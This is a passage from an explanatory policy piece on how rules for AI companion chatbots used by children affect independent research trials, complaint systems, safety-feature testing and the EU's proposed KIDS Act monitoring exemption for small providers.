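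It may also make a trial with minors harder. Operators can use or share a child's personal information from the chatbot only for a few purposes, such as providing the service, protecting users' safety or complying with the law, and research isn't one of them. An operator could argue that a trial protects users' safety, but a cautious one would probably refuse to share the data. An amendment allowing independent research with consent and strict privacy limits would remove that reason to refuse.

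Other parts of the law could help researchers decide what to test. Operators must let outsiders report incidents to them, and the attorney general must set up a public complaints system by January 2028. Complaints can't show how common a problem is, but several about the same character would give an auditor a good reason to test it. By the same date, operators must also test whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Operators could ask the same families, with their consent, about loneliness and time with friends, though the law doesn't require it.

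The EU's proposed KIDS Act would address slower harms more directly, by requiring providers to assess risks before release and keep monitoring afterwards. But Roeingh notes that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. A test before release can't detect dependence that builds up over months, so a small provider could pass the assessment and never have to check how its companion app affected the children who kept using it.
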